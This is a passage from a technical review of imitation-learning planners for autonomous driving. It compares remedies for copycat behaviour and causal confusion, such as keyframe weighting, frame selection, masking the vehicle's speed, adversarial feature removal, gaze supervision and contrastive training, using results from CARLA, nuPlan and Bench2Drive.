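Wen and colleagues tested the method in dense CARLA traffic. Every version was also trained to estimate the vehicle's speed from the image, a task Codevilla and colleagues had introduced to counter the inertia problem. The table gives the percentage of successful drives, with and without the vehicle's speed as an input.

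| Images and weighting | With speed (%) | Without speed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only, equal weights | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Recent images, equal weights | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Recent images, more weight on keyframes | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| Recent images, general change detector | 28.7 | 20.0 |
| Recent images, more weight on rare actions | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| Recent images, more weight on past errors | 3.0 | 10.0 |

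When the planner received a speed reading, adding recent images made its driving worse, and keyframe weighting only brought it back to the level of a planner with a single image. Without the speed reading, a planner needs several images to judge its motion, and keyframe weighting made it drive better than both a single-image planner and a planner with several images but no weighting.

Weighting examples by how rare their actions are did worse than no weighting, possibly because a rare action isn't always a change from the previous one. A vehicle halfway around a tight bend has an unusual steering angle, but repeating the previous angle still works. FlowDrive did gain from balancing path shapes, but its paths cover four seconds, while an action describes one instant. Clustering by path can therefore separate a stationary car that is about to pull away from one that will stay put, even though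 both have the same action.

The last method in the table retrains the planner repeatedly, each time with more weight on whatever it got wrong before. It probably did so badly because the frames a planner gets wrong include some with faulty labels or no predictable answer. Keyframe weighting has some of the same weakness, since a copycat can't predict random errors in the recorded actions either. Wen and colleagues didn't see this problem in their experiments, but they found that too much weight on keyframes made a planner neglect ordinary frames and sometimes fail to keep its lane.

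Weighting reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. To measure copying, the researchers recorded each planner's driving and trained a new copycat on it to predict each action from the previous ones. A lower error means the actions are easier to predict. The error (in hundredths) was 1.60 for the expert's driving, 0.97 for the unweighted planner's and 1.19 for the keyframe planner's, so weighting closed about a third of the gap between the unweighted planner and the expert. When the planners had no speed reading, it closed about two thirds.

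*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) later also found that rebalancing is only a partial fix. It intervened on the planners' inputs and found that the unweighted planner repeated its previous action in nearly half of cases. The keyframe planner did so less often, but still more often than the paper's own method, which did so in 16% of cases.

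### Dropping frames that repeat the last answer

Zimmerlin and colleagues found the same contrast in TransFuser++ between rare actions and changes. Their weights for rare speed classes had given all braking little influence, and removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 on 400 short CARLA routes. Each score is an average of three training runs that varied by about a point, so the difference is small but probably real.

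They then kept every frame in which the target speed or path differed from the previous frame's, plus a random 14% of the others. This left 51% of the data and raised the share of changing frames from about 40% to nearly 80%. The planner trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the number of training steps stayed about the same. Its score on the official CARLA leaderboard rose from 5.2 to 5.6.

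All scores on that leaderboard were low, and the best was 6.9, so a gain of 0.4 is not evidence of better driving. It does suggest that the dropped frames contained little the network needed. Selecting frames saved storage but barely changed driving, even though it almost doubled the share of changing frames. TransFuser++ may not have been copying its previous output much, which would have left this kind of selection little to correct.

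Changing the expert had a much larger effect than either change to the weighting. The expert, PDM-Lite, originally braked even for hidden pedestrians. The researchers adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, once the pedestrian was clearly visible. Planners trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, while the expert's own collision rate stayed the same. Giving the old braking frames more weight could not have had this effect, because those images often didn't show the reason for braking.

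### New scenes instead of repeated ones

Duplicating a scene increases its share of the data without adding new streets, vehicles or timings. DriveIRL's duplicates varied slightly because training shifted the vehicle's starting position and speed at random, but the traffic around it was the same each time. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann et al., 2026) describes the same limit in CARLA. In the standard training routes, one type of motorway scenario occurs only six times while others occur 40 times. Developers usually repeat the rare routes and vary the weather and camera angle, but a network can still memorise the six locations.

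The researchers therefore wrote a program that generates new routes. It searches all of CARLA's towns for places that suit a scenario, then varies the distances along the route and details such as the gaps between vehicles. It can produce over 100,000 combinations. The researchers recorded 8,000 of them, spread evenly over the scenario types. They trained their planner, BevAD, on the standard routes alone and then with the new ones added.

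| Bench2Drive success rate (%) | Standard routes | With 8,000 new routes |
|---|---|---|
| All routes | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| Merging | 55.8 | 71.7 |
| Overtaking | 53.3 | 74.1 |
| Emergency braking | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| Giving way | 46.7 | 76.7 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The gain is much larger than the variation between training runs, which was two to three points for the overall rate. To test the effect of data quantity, Holtz and colleagues also trained on five sets with the same mix of scenarios, each about twice the size of the one before. Success rose with each doubling. For a version that outputs a single best plan, the rise slowed after about 8,000 scenes, as in earlier studies of closed-loop driving. For a version that refines random noise into one of several possible plans, the rise did not slow within the range they tested.

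In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, increasing the training data from 10 to 100 hours of driving in one town made a planner worse in a new town with new weather. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the network and the test, and Bench2Drive uses towns that BevAD had seen in training. Still, the variety of the training data is a plausible reason for the different outcomes. The new BevAD data were also balanced, but Holtz and colleagues didn't compare them with an unbalanced set that was equally large and varied, so we can't tell from this experiment how much balance contributed.

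Some signs of shortcut learning remained after training on more data. Driving through red lights accounted for 19% of BevAD's remaining failed runs. In one of these, the planner waited for pedestrians to cross, then drove off while the light was still red. Holtz and colleagues interpret this as a sign of causal confusion.

Faulty labels can also create a misleading cue, and recording more data with the same faults would only repeat it. Bench2Drive's training set lacks labels for parked vehicles in all but two of CARLA's towns. It also has incomplete labels for some traffic lights and misplaced boxes around many signs and pedestrians. A network trained on these labels learns to detect moving cars but not parked ones. According to Holtz and colleagues, the planner could then use this difference as a shortcut. They recorded their own data to avoid the problem, but didn't measure how it affects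 driving.

The network's design matters too. Trained on the same standard routes, an early version of BevAD succeeded on 36% of test routes when its planning module received a detailed grid of overhead features. Removing the edges of the grid and merging the remaining cells into larger patches raised success to 57%, a gain as large as that from the 8,000 new routes. Before the change, the planner often attended to distant spots that were irrelevant to the manoeuvre. Both versions had almost the same average open-loop error.

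### When extra weight stops mattering

Weighting frames differently changes what a network learns only while it can't reduce its error on some frames without increasing it on others. If a planner reproduces every recorded path exactly, the loss on each frame is zero, so the total is zero under any set of weights. A sufficiently large network can come close to this, and then the weights may affect only which of the possible low-loss solutions training reaches.

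Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with classification. They trained networks to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of new images classified as dogs. For an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same answer, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each weighted model in this comparison was a majority vote of nine networks, which tends to raise agreement. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model trained to classify whether two sentences had the same meaning.

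A short calculation shows why the effect fades. Let m be the margin by which a network prefers the right class for some example. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. An example with weight k then has the loss

k·e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln k)

A weight of k has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln k, which is about 5.5 for a weight of 256. When margins are around 6, this completely changes which examples have the most influence on training. But a larger margin always lowers the loss, so margins keep growing if training continues, and a shift of 5.5 hardly matters once they reach 100.

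Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored some of the weighting's effect. The calculation suggests that this happens because the penalty keeps the margins from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, also restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This is awkward for engineers, because the effect of a given weight then depends on settings they chose for other reasons.

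Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain these observations formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Real training always stops after a finite number of steps, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that importance weights can still help in that case, depending on how they change the margins and how well they match the training data to the intended use.

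Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied the case closest to shortcut learning, in which a misleading cue agrees with the label in most examples. They found that very large networks could do badly on the rare exceptions even when training gave them extra weight, because a network can memorise a few exceptions and keep using the cue for everything else. Discarding examples from the majority worked better. Zimmerlin and colleagues also discard examples when they select frames, but these are mainly near-copies of others, so this probably does less harm than discarding whole scenes.

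The driving results suggest that planners often stop well short of a perfect fit. In Wen and colleagues' test without the speed reading, the planner with equal weights ended with a higher average error on its own training frames than the planner with keyframe weights. It had learned to copy even though a better fit was available, so reweighting could still change what it learned. FlowDrive's developers used the network from pass 110 of 400 because its scores in reactive traffic fell with longer training, which they attribute to memorising how the surrounding vehicles had behaved. It is unknown whether the advantage of path clusters would have lasted through all 400 passes.

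### What sampling can and cannot correct

Sampling works best when the recordings contain many different examples of a neglected manoeuvre and the grouping picks them out. Turns in nuPlan meet both conditions because they are numerous, despite being a small share of the data, and their paths look different from straight driving. Starts and stops also meet both conditions if the method looks for a change in the action. Sampling works less well when the scenes in a group are nearly identical, or when all braking is treated as a single class, which doesn't pick out the neglected examples.

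Reweighting the training data cannot add counterexamples that are missing from the recordings. For the planner that swerved whenever it detected traffic cones, repeating the recordings of roadworks would have strengthened the link between cones and swerving.

An engineer might be able to tell the two cases apart before training by adapting Wen and colleagues' copycat network. They could train a small network on only a suspected cue, such as the presence of cones, and look for frames where its prediction is badly wrong. If it fails on many varied frames, the recordings contain counterexamples, and giving them more weight may help. If it almost never fails, there is nothing to reweight. This works only for cues that somebody already suspects, and nobody has yet reported trying it on cones.

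An expert's skill can leave a gap in the training data. In one failure of TransFuser++ at night, a pedestrian stands on the road after a turn and is barely visible until the headlights reach them. The expert knows the pedestrian's position from the simulator and brakes earlier, so according to Zimmerlin and colleagues, the planner never learned to brake for a pedestrian who appears at such short range. Duplicating the expert's early stops would not add any examples of late braking.

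Developers can sometimes create the missing frames, as Jaeger and colleagues did with shifted camera views. BevAD's training rotates the planner's overhead view by up to 22.5 degrees, shifts it sideways by up to 0.75 metres, and adjusts the correct path to match. Without these altered views, success on Bench2Drive fell from 57% to 34%, and the planner left its lane or hit fixed objects nearly six times as often. But the method changes only the vehicle's position and angle in the scene. A late-braking example needs a new recording or a simulator, because the pedestrian, the vehicle's speed and the correct response all have to change together.

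## Does hiding or separating the vehicle's own motion help?

Rebalancing the data leaves the misleading input in place, so a planner can still copy its own motion wherever that works. A more direct remedy is to limit the planner's information about that motion, either during training or permanently, but the planner needs some of that information to drive.

### Erasing the past in half the examples

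Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained *ChauffeurNet*, a planner built at Waymo, on about 60 days of human driving. Its input is a stack of overhead images, one of which shows the vehicle's positions over the last eight seconds as a trail of dots. A network trained on such data could learn to stop at stop signs only when the trail shows the vehicle already slowing down. When that network drives, the trail shows only the motion the network itself has produced, so the vehicle would never start to brake.

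To prevent this, the researchers erased the trail in a random half of the training examples, leaving only the current position. In those examples, the network has to predict the coming motion from the rest of the scene.

In a direct test of this, the final planner behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenes both with and without the stop signs, and in another 20 with and without other vehicles. It also drove a real car. But every version in the paper had the erased trails, so no comparison isolates the effect of erasing them. Cutting long waits from the recordings may have helped separately.

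Hiding the vehicle's past path was not enough by itself. The simplest version, which used only this change and plain imitation, handled stop signs and red lights well, but it hit a parked car in about half of 20 test scenes and never recovered when it started out of position before a bend. The final version also trained on artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road. It drove far better despite a larger open-loop error.

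Random removal also has a weakness in principle. Extrapolating the trail is still an easy way to get a low error in the training examples that keep it, so a flexible network could learn to copy the trail when it has one and look at the road when it doesn't. It would then copy on every real drive, because the trail is always there. The erased examples do force the network to learn something about the scene, so the easy cue can't completely stop it from learning the harder ones. In Cercola and colleagues' terms, random removal makes information about the scene available without guaranteeing it authority over the plan.

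### Planning without history or speed

In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) permanently removed inputs from their planners and measured the effect on nuPlan. All versions received a map, the traffic lights and the recent movements of other road users. Some also received the vehicle's past motion, while others received only its current state, to which the researchers added one variable at a time. The scores below, out of 100, come from 15-second closed-loop drives in 280 scenarios.

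| What the planner knows of its own motion | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| The same, plus velocity | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| The same, plus acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| The same, plus steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

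The planner with past motion had the best open-loop score but drove worst, by about 15 to 25 points. Dauner and colleagues had found the same reversal with a much simpler network. More surprisingly, the planner that drove best in the table has no information about the vehicle's speed. Its position and heading add almost nothing, because the planner measures the whole scene from the vehicle's centre.

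The harm from adding velocity is less certain than the harm from adding history. Elsewhere in the paper, the planner with all the variables has a reactive score of 74.79 instead of 77.52, apparently from another training run. Gaps of three or four points could therefore be partly due to chance.

The planners without history had also trained on disturbed examples, in which the researchers shifted the vehicle's state at random, re-centred the scene on its new position and kept the expert's path as the target. This table gives closed-loop scores in replayed traffic from a further experiment, with and without that extra training. The last row is for a planner that receives the vehicle's state only part of the time.

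| What the planner knows of its own motion | Without disturbed examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading only | 71.86 | 85.99 |
| The same, plus velocity and acceleration | 80.67 | 81.76 |
| All variables, masked at random | 77.28 | 86.48 |

Without the disturbed examples, the planner given its velocity and acceleration scored almost nine points higher than the one without them. Hiding the speed helped only when the planner was also trained on those examples, so an engineer who only deleted the speed input might end up with a worse planner. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the planners with velocity or history gained so little from the disturbed examples because they mainly extrapolate.

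### What a planner needs its speed for

A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a steady rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20 metres per second. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the slower vehicle can stop in time, but the faster one has to swerve or hit the pedestrian. A planner that has no information about the vehicle's speed must output the same plan in both cases.

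Hiding the vehicle's past motion can make it unclear how far the vehicle will travel. When Bansal and colleagues erased the trail of past positions from ChauffeurNet's input, the network's prediction for the next position spread out along the road. The ambiguity also appears in the nuPlan open-loop scores. On a second set of 280 more difficult scenarios, the score was 85.93 with all the variables and 71.43 with only position and heading.

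A planner without a speed reading may also infer its speed from another input, as PlanT 2.0 did from the speed limit. The closed-loop scores probably understate the problem, because nuPlan's simulated controller follows the plan only as fast as the vehicle can respond, so it would smooth out the error when a plan starts at the wrong speed.

Masking is a compromise that makes the network learn to plan without some of the vehicle's state variables but still lets it use all of them when it drives. Cheng and colleagues' final planner, PlanTF, turns each state variable into a separate vector. During training, each vector except those for position and heading has a 75% chance of being dropped, and an attention layer combines the rest.

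Masking raised the closed-loop score from 83.19 to 86.48 in replayed traffic and from 74.79 to 80.59 in reactive traffic. The open-loop score fell slightly, from 88.55 to 87.07. In harder scenarios, masking added 5.1 points in replayed traffic and 2.7 in reactive traffic.

PlanTF's scores are much closer to those of the planner with no speed input. PlanTF is ahead by about one point in the ordinary scenarios. In the difficult ones, it is four points ahead in replayed traffic and about one behind in reactive traffic. A masked version without the steering angle scored 75.75 in ordinary reactive traffic, well below the 79.38 of the planner with only position and heading. Masking clearly makes a speed input less harmful, but it's less clear that a planner drives better with a masked speed input than with no speed input.

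Heavier masking worked better in replayed traffic, with scores of 81.70, 83.71 and 86.48 at masking rates of 25%, 50% and 75%. If the program drops each variable independently, a rate of 75% hides velocity, acceleration and steering together in 42% of examples and shows all three in fewer than 2%. Learning a separate rule for copying when all three are visible would then do little to lower the training error, which may be why the loophole in random removal matters less here.

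Some direct evidence indicates that masking changed what the network relies on. In one left turn, the researchers raised the steering angle in the input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians (about 9 to 29 degrees). The unmasked planner's path then left the road, while the masked planner reacted less. The network's gradients in that scene supported the same conclusion, but this is only one scene.

PlanTF also beat the rule-based PDM-Closed in the difficult scenarios with replayed traffic, by 72.68 to 65.07. That comparison favours PlanTF, because Cheng and colleagues had selected the scenarios on which PDM-Closed did worst. When the traffic was reactive, PDM-Closed still beat PlanTF in these scenarios, by 75.18 to 61.70.

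Later imitation planners have scored higher than PlanTF. *CarPLAN* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop scores of 91.4 and 84.6 for its own planner on a larger nuPlan test, compared with 85.3 and 77.1 for PlanTF. CarPLAN mainly adds a training task on the changing distances to surrounding objects and a set of sub-networks for different situations. Reliance on the vehicle's own motion was therefore probably not the only thing limiting PlanTF's performance.

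### When successive images give the motion away

Speed is simple to mask when it is a separate number, but a planner with several camera images can also estimate its speed from how the scene shifts between them, and then infer whether it has just been braking. In the keyframe-weighting experiments, planners with recent images still copied previous actions when they had no speed reading. Restricting the planner to one image removes most of the visual cue to its own speed, but also much of its information about how other vehicles are moving.

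PlanTF's input format avoids this problem. If the planner measures all positions from the vehicle's current position, a parked car's past positions are all the same, no matter how fast the vehicle has been moving.

For inputs that do reveal the motion, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* proposes to remove the previous action from the network's internal features. An encoder E turns recent observations into features eₜ, and a decoder F turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary D, tries to work out the expert's previous action aₜ₋₁ from the features. Training solves

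min over E, F, max over D: 𝔼[L(F(eₜ), aₜ)] + λ·KL(p(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α·L(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

where L is the squared error. The first term is ordinary imitation. In the second, the encoder outputs a normal distribution p with mean μₜ and the features are a random sample from it. The KL divergence measures how far p is from a standard normal distribution, so this term charges the encoder for all the information it passes on, whether about the past or anything else. The last term sets the encoder against the adversary. D adjusts itself to predict the previous action accurately, while E adjusts the features to make D fail. The constants λ and α set the strength of the two penalties.

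The adversary also has to receive the correct current action aₜ. In the recording of 600 frames with six switches, the previous and current actions agree in 594 frames. Without this input to the adversary, the encoder could hide the previous action completely only by hiding the current one too, and the decoder could then no longer predict it. Given aₜ, the adversary can predict that the previous action was the same and be right in 594 frames. The features can help it only with the six switches, so the encoder can keep the information needed to predict the current action without helping the adversary.

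The experiments used six simulated robots. The networks received only joint positions, so they needed positions from at least two moments to estimate speed. The table shows the rewards for three of the robots, where higher is better.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest moment only | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Two moments | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Two moments, dropout on the older one | 223 | 283 | 406 |
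| Full method | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| Full method without the adversary | 473 | 962 | 1,260 |
| Full method, adversary without aₜ | 322 | 1,310 | 795 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The full method had the best average, or one within the margin of the best, on all six robots. The adversary was important on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah the information penalty alone did just as well. Without aₜ, the adversary hurt performance on some robots but not on others.

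Measurements on Hopper confirm that adversarial training removes information about the previous action from the network's features. Given the current action and an ordinary network's features, a new predictor could recover the previous action with an error of 0.38 thousandths. With features from adversarial training, its error was 5.97 thousandths, no better than the 5.00 it had from the current action alone. The error in predicting the expert's next action also rose, from 0.89 to 9.48 thousandths, yet the robot earned more reward, so selecting networks by their fit to the recordings would have rejected the better one.

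On five of the six robots, dropout scored below plain imitation using inputs from two moments. The paper attributes this to the previous action being spread over many inputs, whereas ChauffeurNet kept the past in one place and could erase it completely. Dropout on the older positions also removes information about speed that these robots need.

None of these experiments involved driving, and according to the paper, "the improvement in image-based experiments is not significant yet". The paper is therefore weak support for using the adversary in a camera-based planner.

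*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* instead has a network predict the residual aₜ − aₜ₋₁, the change from the expert's last action. The benefit is more likely to come from the features the network learns than from the new target itself, since a network can't predict a change from the last action alone and has to represent what triggers it. Even with the new target, predicting "no change" is right in 594 of the 600 frames, and adding that prediction to the last action gives the copying rule again.

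A fourth approach, which Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) call priming in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, keeps the history and gives the network an additional input that is easier to use. In the resulting planner, PrimeNet, one model predicts an action from a single frame, and a second model receives this prediction along with several frames, as described in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025). The first model can't easily infer the last action, so its rough prediction has to come mostly from the present scene. *Fighting Fire with Fire* reports that priming worked significantly better than several established methods in CARLA, in simulated robot control and in image classification.

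The theoretical argument for priming is that networks learn simple rules more readily, so a planner given a better and simpler shortcut will rely less on a bad one. The rough answer doesn't have to be more accurate than copying, because the network can use a ready-made action more easily than one it must first infer from two images. By the same argument, priming should help less if the planner also receives its speed or last action as a number, because the bad shortcut is then just as simple.

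### Separate branches for scene and motion

AdaptiveAD, the planner in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, builds on VAD and keeps the ego status but confines it to one part of the network. The paper attributes the problem more to VAD's early mixing of ego status into its overhead features than to the shortage of turns in nuScenes, because the early mixing lets ego status reach the planning module without any analysis of the scene.

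AdaptiveAD processes the same camera images in two branches. The scene branch builds its overhead features without the ego status. It detects road users and lane markings, and gathers information from them into a vector that represents a possible plan. The motion branch uses the ego status to build a second set of overhead features, and it skips detection. It predicts points from the vehicle's own motion and starts its search for relevant features there.

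A fusion module then combines the two plans. It starts from an average of the scene branch's overhead features, which summarizes the surroundings. Attention layers pass information between the two plans and then weigh them to produce the final trajectory. In principle, the planner can rely on its own motion on a straight road and on the scene at a junction, like the planner in the earlier calculation that had a separate weight for each kind of scene.

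Separation leaves the scene branch without the ego status, so it can't correct for the vehicle's movement between images, and moving objects blur in its overhead features. The researchers therefore train these features to resemble those of the motion branch, mainly around other road users. They also add a training task that links the planned path to the map. The table shows open-loop results on nuScenes as they added each part.

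| Version | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One branch, with ego status | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Two branches and fusion | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Scene features trained to match the motion branch | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Fusion starts from the scene summary | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Extra map task | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Separating the branches made the L2 error worse, and the whole improvement came from the later additions. The collision rates differ by only a few plans. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* reports an L2 error of 0.63 metres for AdaptiveAD under a command to turn, against 0.91 for VAD, which is a substantial improvement. The paper also claims a lower collision rate in turns, 0.16% against 0.18%, but with roughly 670 samples, each rate amounts to about one colliding plan.

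To test whether the planners relied on ego status, the researchers gave both trained planners false speeds, in open loop on nuScenes and in closed loop on Bench2Drive.

| Speed given to the planner | L2 error, VAD (m) | L2 error, AdaptiveAD (m) | Driving score, VAD | Driving score, AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 | 0.47 | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Zero | 5.54 | 4.08 | 14.63 | 19.91 |
| Halved | 3.05 | 2.41 | 41.22 | 45.81 |
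| Raised by half | 3.22 | 2.74 | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| Always 100 m/s | 14.93 | 5.06 | 6.14 | 9.42 |

AdaptiveAD has a smaller error than VAD in every row, but it starts from a smaller one. Setting the speed to zero multiplies its error by 8.7, compared with 9.1 for VAD. The relative increases differ clearly only at the absurd reading of 100 metres per second, where the error grows by a factor of about 11 for AdaptiveAD and 24 for VAD. In closed loop, AdaptiveAD keeps 40% of its driving score at a false speed of zero, and VAD keeps 33%. On NAVSIM, AdaptiveAD keeps 71% and VAD keeps 63%. These gains are modest, given that AdaptiveAD was designed to block the shortcut.

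A planner that only continued its current motion would slow down at each step if it always received half its true speed, and would soon stop. Both planners kept 93% of their driving score on Bench2Drive when given halved speeds, so even VAD must do more than copy its speed there.

As in the earlier test on VAD, false speeds alone can't prove a shortcut. Keeping the speed correct and changing the road ahead would be a better test. The paper does this only informally, with example scenes in which a stopped vehicle blocks the way. VAD plans a path into the vehicle, while AdaptiveAD plans a path around it. The researchers also applied the false speeds only to the finished planner, and the component tests are all open loop, so the results don't show whether separation itself or one of the other additions made the planner more robust.

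The ego status may not be fully confined to the motion branch either. When the scene branch learns to match the motion branch's features, it could pick up information about the vehicle's speed. The paper's supplement acknowledges this but argues from the design, without a measurement, that any leak is negligible, because the matching concentrates on other road users and the information would have to pass through several further steps. The planner also uses a two-second sequence of images, which may reveal the speed to the scene branch directly. Training a small decoder to predict the speed from the scene branch's features would show how much speed information they contain, and changing only that information would show whether it still affects the plan.

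## Can causal methods make a planner use the right cues?

Masking or isolating the ego status helps only against a cue that an engineer already suspects. Causal methods aim more generally to find which inputs the expert's action depends on and to make the planner depend on the same ones. Recordings alone are often not enough to identify these inputs, so the methods add something else, such as an experiment, a record of where a driver looked, an altered scene or an assumption about physics.

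### One network for every set of causes

De Haan and colleagues treat the problem as a choice among sets of inputs. If a planner receives n variables, each may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets. Instead of training a network for each set, they train a single network f to minimise

𝔼_G[ℓ(f(X ⊙ G, G), A)]

Here X is the input, A is the expert's action and ℓ is the prediction error. G is a random list of n zeros and ones that marks which variables count as causes. The product X ⊙ G sets all the other variables to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a variable that was set to zero from one that was already zero.

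After training, choosing a value of G turns the network into a policy that uses only those inputs. In the example with the brake light on the dashboard, one value gives a driver that sees only the road and another gives a driver that sees only the light. Both may fit the recordings, so the choice between them needs new evidence, which the method can collect in two ways:

- It can ask the expert. The program drives with a mixture of the policies, finds the situations in which they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. Policies that match the answers score higher.
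- It can act. The program drives with one policy at a time and scores each set of inputs by the reward that its policy earns.

To avoid trying every set, the program fits a linear model, in which each variable raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, and uses it to choose which sets to try next. With 30 variables, there are over a billion sets but only 30 amounts to estimate. The linear model could be wrong if two variables are useful only in combination.

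De Haan and colleagues report that their method needs orders of magnitude fewer expert answers than DAgger, an older method that keeps asking the expert about situations the planner reaches. They also report that their method outperforms random removal of inputs, as in ChauffeurNet. They describe random removal as using the whole mixture of policies, while their method picks one policy from it.

This selection is good evidence that the chosen policy uses a workable cue, because a policy that waits for its own brake light would drive badly or contradict the expert. But the experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games. Driving is harder because the method needs inputs that represent the cause and the misleading cue as separate variables, which camera pixels don't do. The method also requires letting bad policies drive, or putting a human in dangerous situations to see what they would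 do, so it is much easier to use in a simulator.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) needs neither expert answers nor rewards. It chooses the state in which each demonstration starts and uses the results to decide which inputs to mask. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm, its policy performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand. A driving simulator could similarly start the expert at random speeds, so that the initial speed no longer reveals whether the expert has already begun to brake.

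### Hiding objects and following a driver's gaze

Hiding random pixels of a camera image does little, because the neighbouring pixels still show the same object. OREO, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides whole objects instead. As *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a separate network assigns each part of the image one of a limited number of codes, and parts with the same code tend to show the same kind of object. During training, OREO randomly hides all the parts that share a code. This discourages the planner from depending on a single object, but OREO has no information about which objects matter, so it hides pedestrians as readily as brake lights.

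GABRIL gets that information from an eye tracker. For each frame, it builds a mask g that is bright where the driver looked, with weaker spots for the frames just before and after. It then trains the network with the loss

imitation error + λ‖φ(ψ(o)) − g‖²

where ψ(o) stands for the network's features for image o, and φ condenses them into a map of where the network is most active. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. The planner doesn't need an eye tracker when it drives.

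The theory behind GABRIL assumes that a driver's gaze stays the same when only misleading cues change. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that this isn't always true, since experts get distracted. Gaze also shows where a driver is looking, but not how the driver should respond to what is there. A driver passing roadworks in another lane may well look at the cones, and the mask would not teach the network that these cones require no swerve.

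The researchers tested both methods on 15 Atari games, with and without an on-screen symbol showing the previous action. The last column below gives the average share of its score that each method lost when the symbol appeared, calculated from the printed scores.

| Method | Gain over behaviour cloning, normal screen | Gain with the symbol | Score lost to the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 30% |
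| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |

OREO improved on plain behaviour cloning's scores by about the same amount with and without the misleading symbol on screen. In this test, OREO's gain therefore doesn't come from resisting the misleading cue, whereas part of GABRIL's does. A competing team ran the OREO experiments, and OREO's own developers might have got better results.

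Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose ten Bench2Drive tasks that seemed especially prone to causal confusion and recorded 71 minutes of human driving in CARLA. GABRIL improved the driving score of behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The researchers left out OREO because it trained too slowly. They trained only one planner per method, so chance may account for some of the gain. They also didn't plant a cue that could show why the score rose.

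The paper also shows activity maps from GABRIL's planner that highlight a bicycle and oncoming cars. Training pushed these maps to resemble human gaze, so the resemblance does not prove that the steering depends on the highlighted objects. GABRIL is also not a remedy for copycat behaviour, which its developers say they did not design it to address.

### Scenes that demand another action

Engineers can also construct counterexamples that are missing from the training data. PLUTO, a nuPlan planner that Cheng, Chen and Chen published in 2024, does this during training. According to Yun and colleagues, it removes the vehicle ahead or inverts the traffic light so that the scene requires a different action.

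Nobody recorded what the expert would do in the altered scene, so ordinary imitation has no target for it. PLUTO uses contrastive training, which compares the network's features for different scenes. A common form of contrastive loss is

−log[e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ))]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the original scene and a copy that calls for the same action, s⁻ is its similarity to a copy that calls for a different one, and τ is a constant. If the features ignore traffic lights, inverting the light leaves them unchanged. Then s⁻ has its maximum value and the loss can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. To reduce it further, the network has to represent the light.

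However, the loss doesn't specify how the planner should respond to the light. In the terms of Cercola and colleagues, the loss makes the information available without giving it authority over the plan.

Yun and colleagues list closed-loop scores for PLUTO and for PlanTF, the earlier planner that masks its state variables.

| nuPlan test | Replayed traffic, PlanTF | Replayed traffic, PLUTO | Reactive traffic, PlanTF | Reactive traffic, PLUTO |
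|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large validation set | 85.3 | 88.9 | 77.1 | 80.0 |
| Random scenarios | 85.6 | 89.9 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| Difficult scenarios | 69.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 | 59.7 |

PLUTO is ahead on all three tests in replayed traffic but on only one in reactive traffic. The two planners differ in much more than contrastive training, so these scores can't isolate its effect. A more direct test would compare versions of PLUTO trained with and without the contrastive loss, measuring whether each plans a higher speed when the vehicle ahead is removed from new scenes.

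### Averaging over contexts

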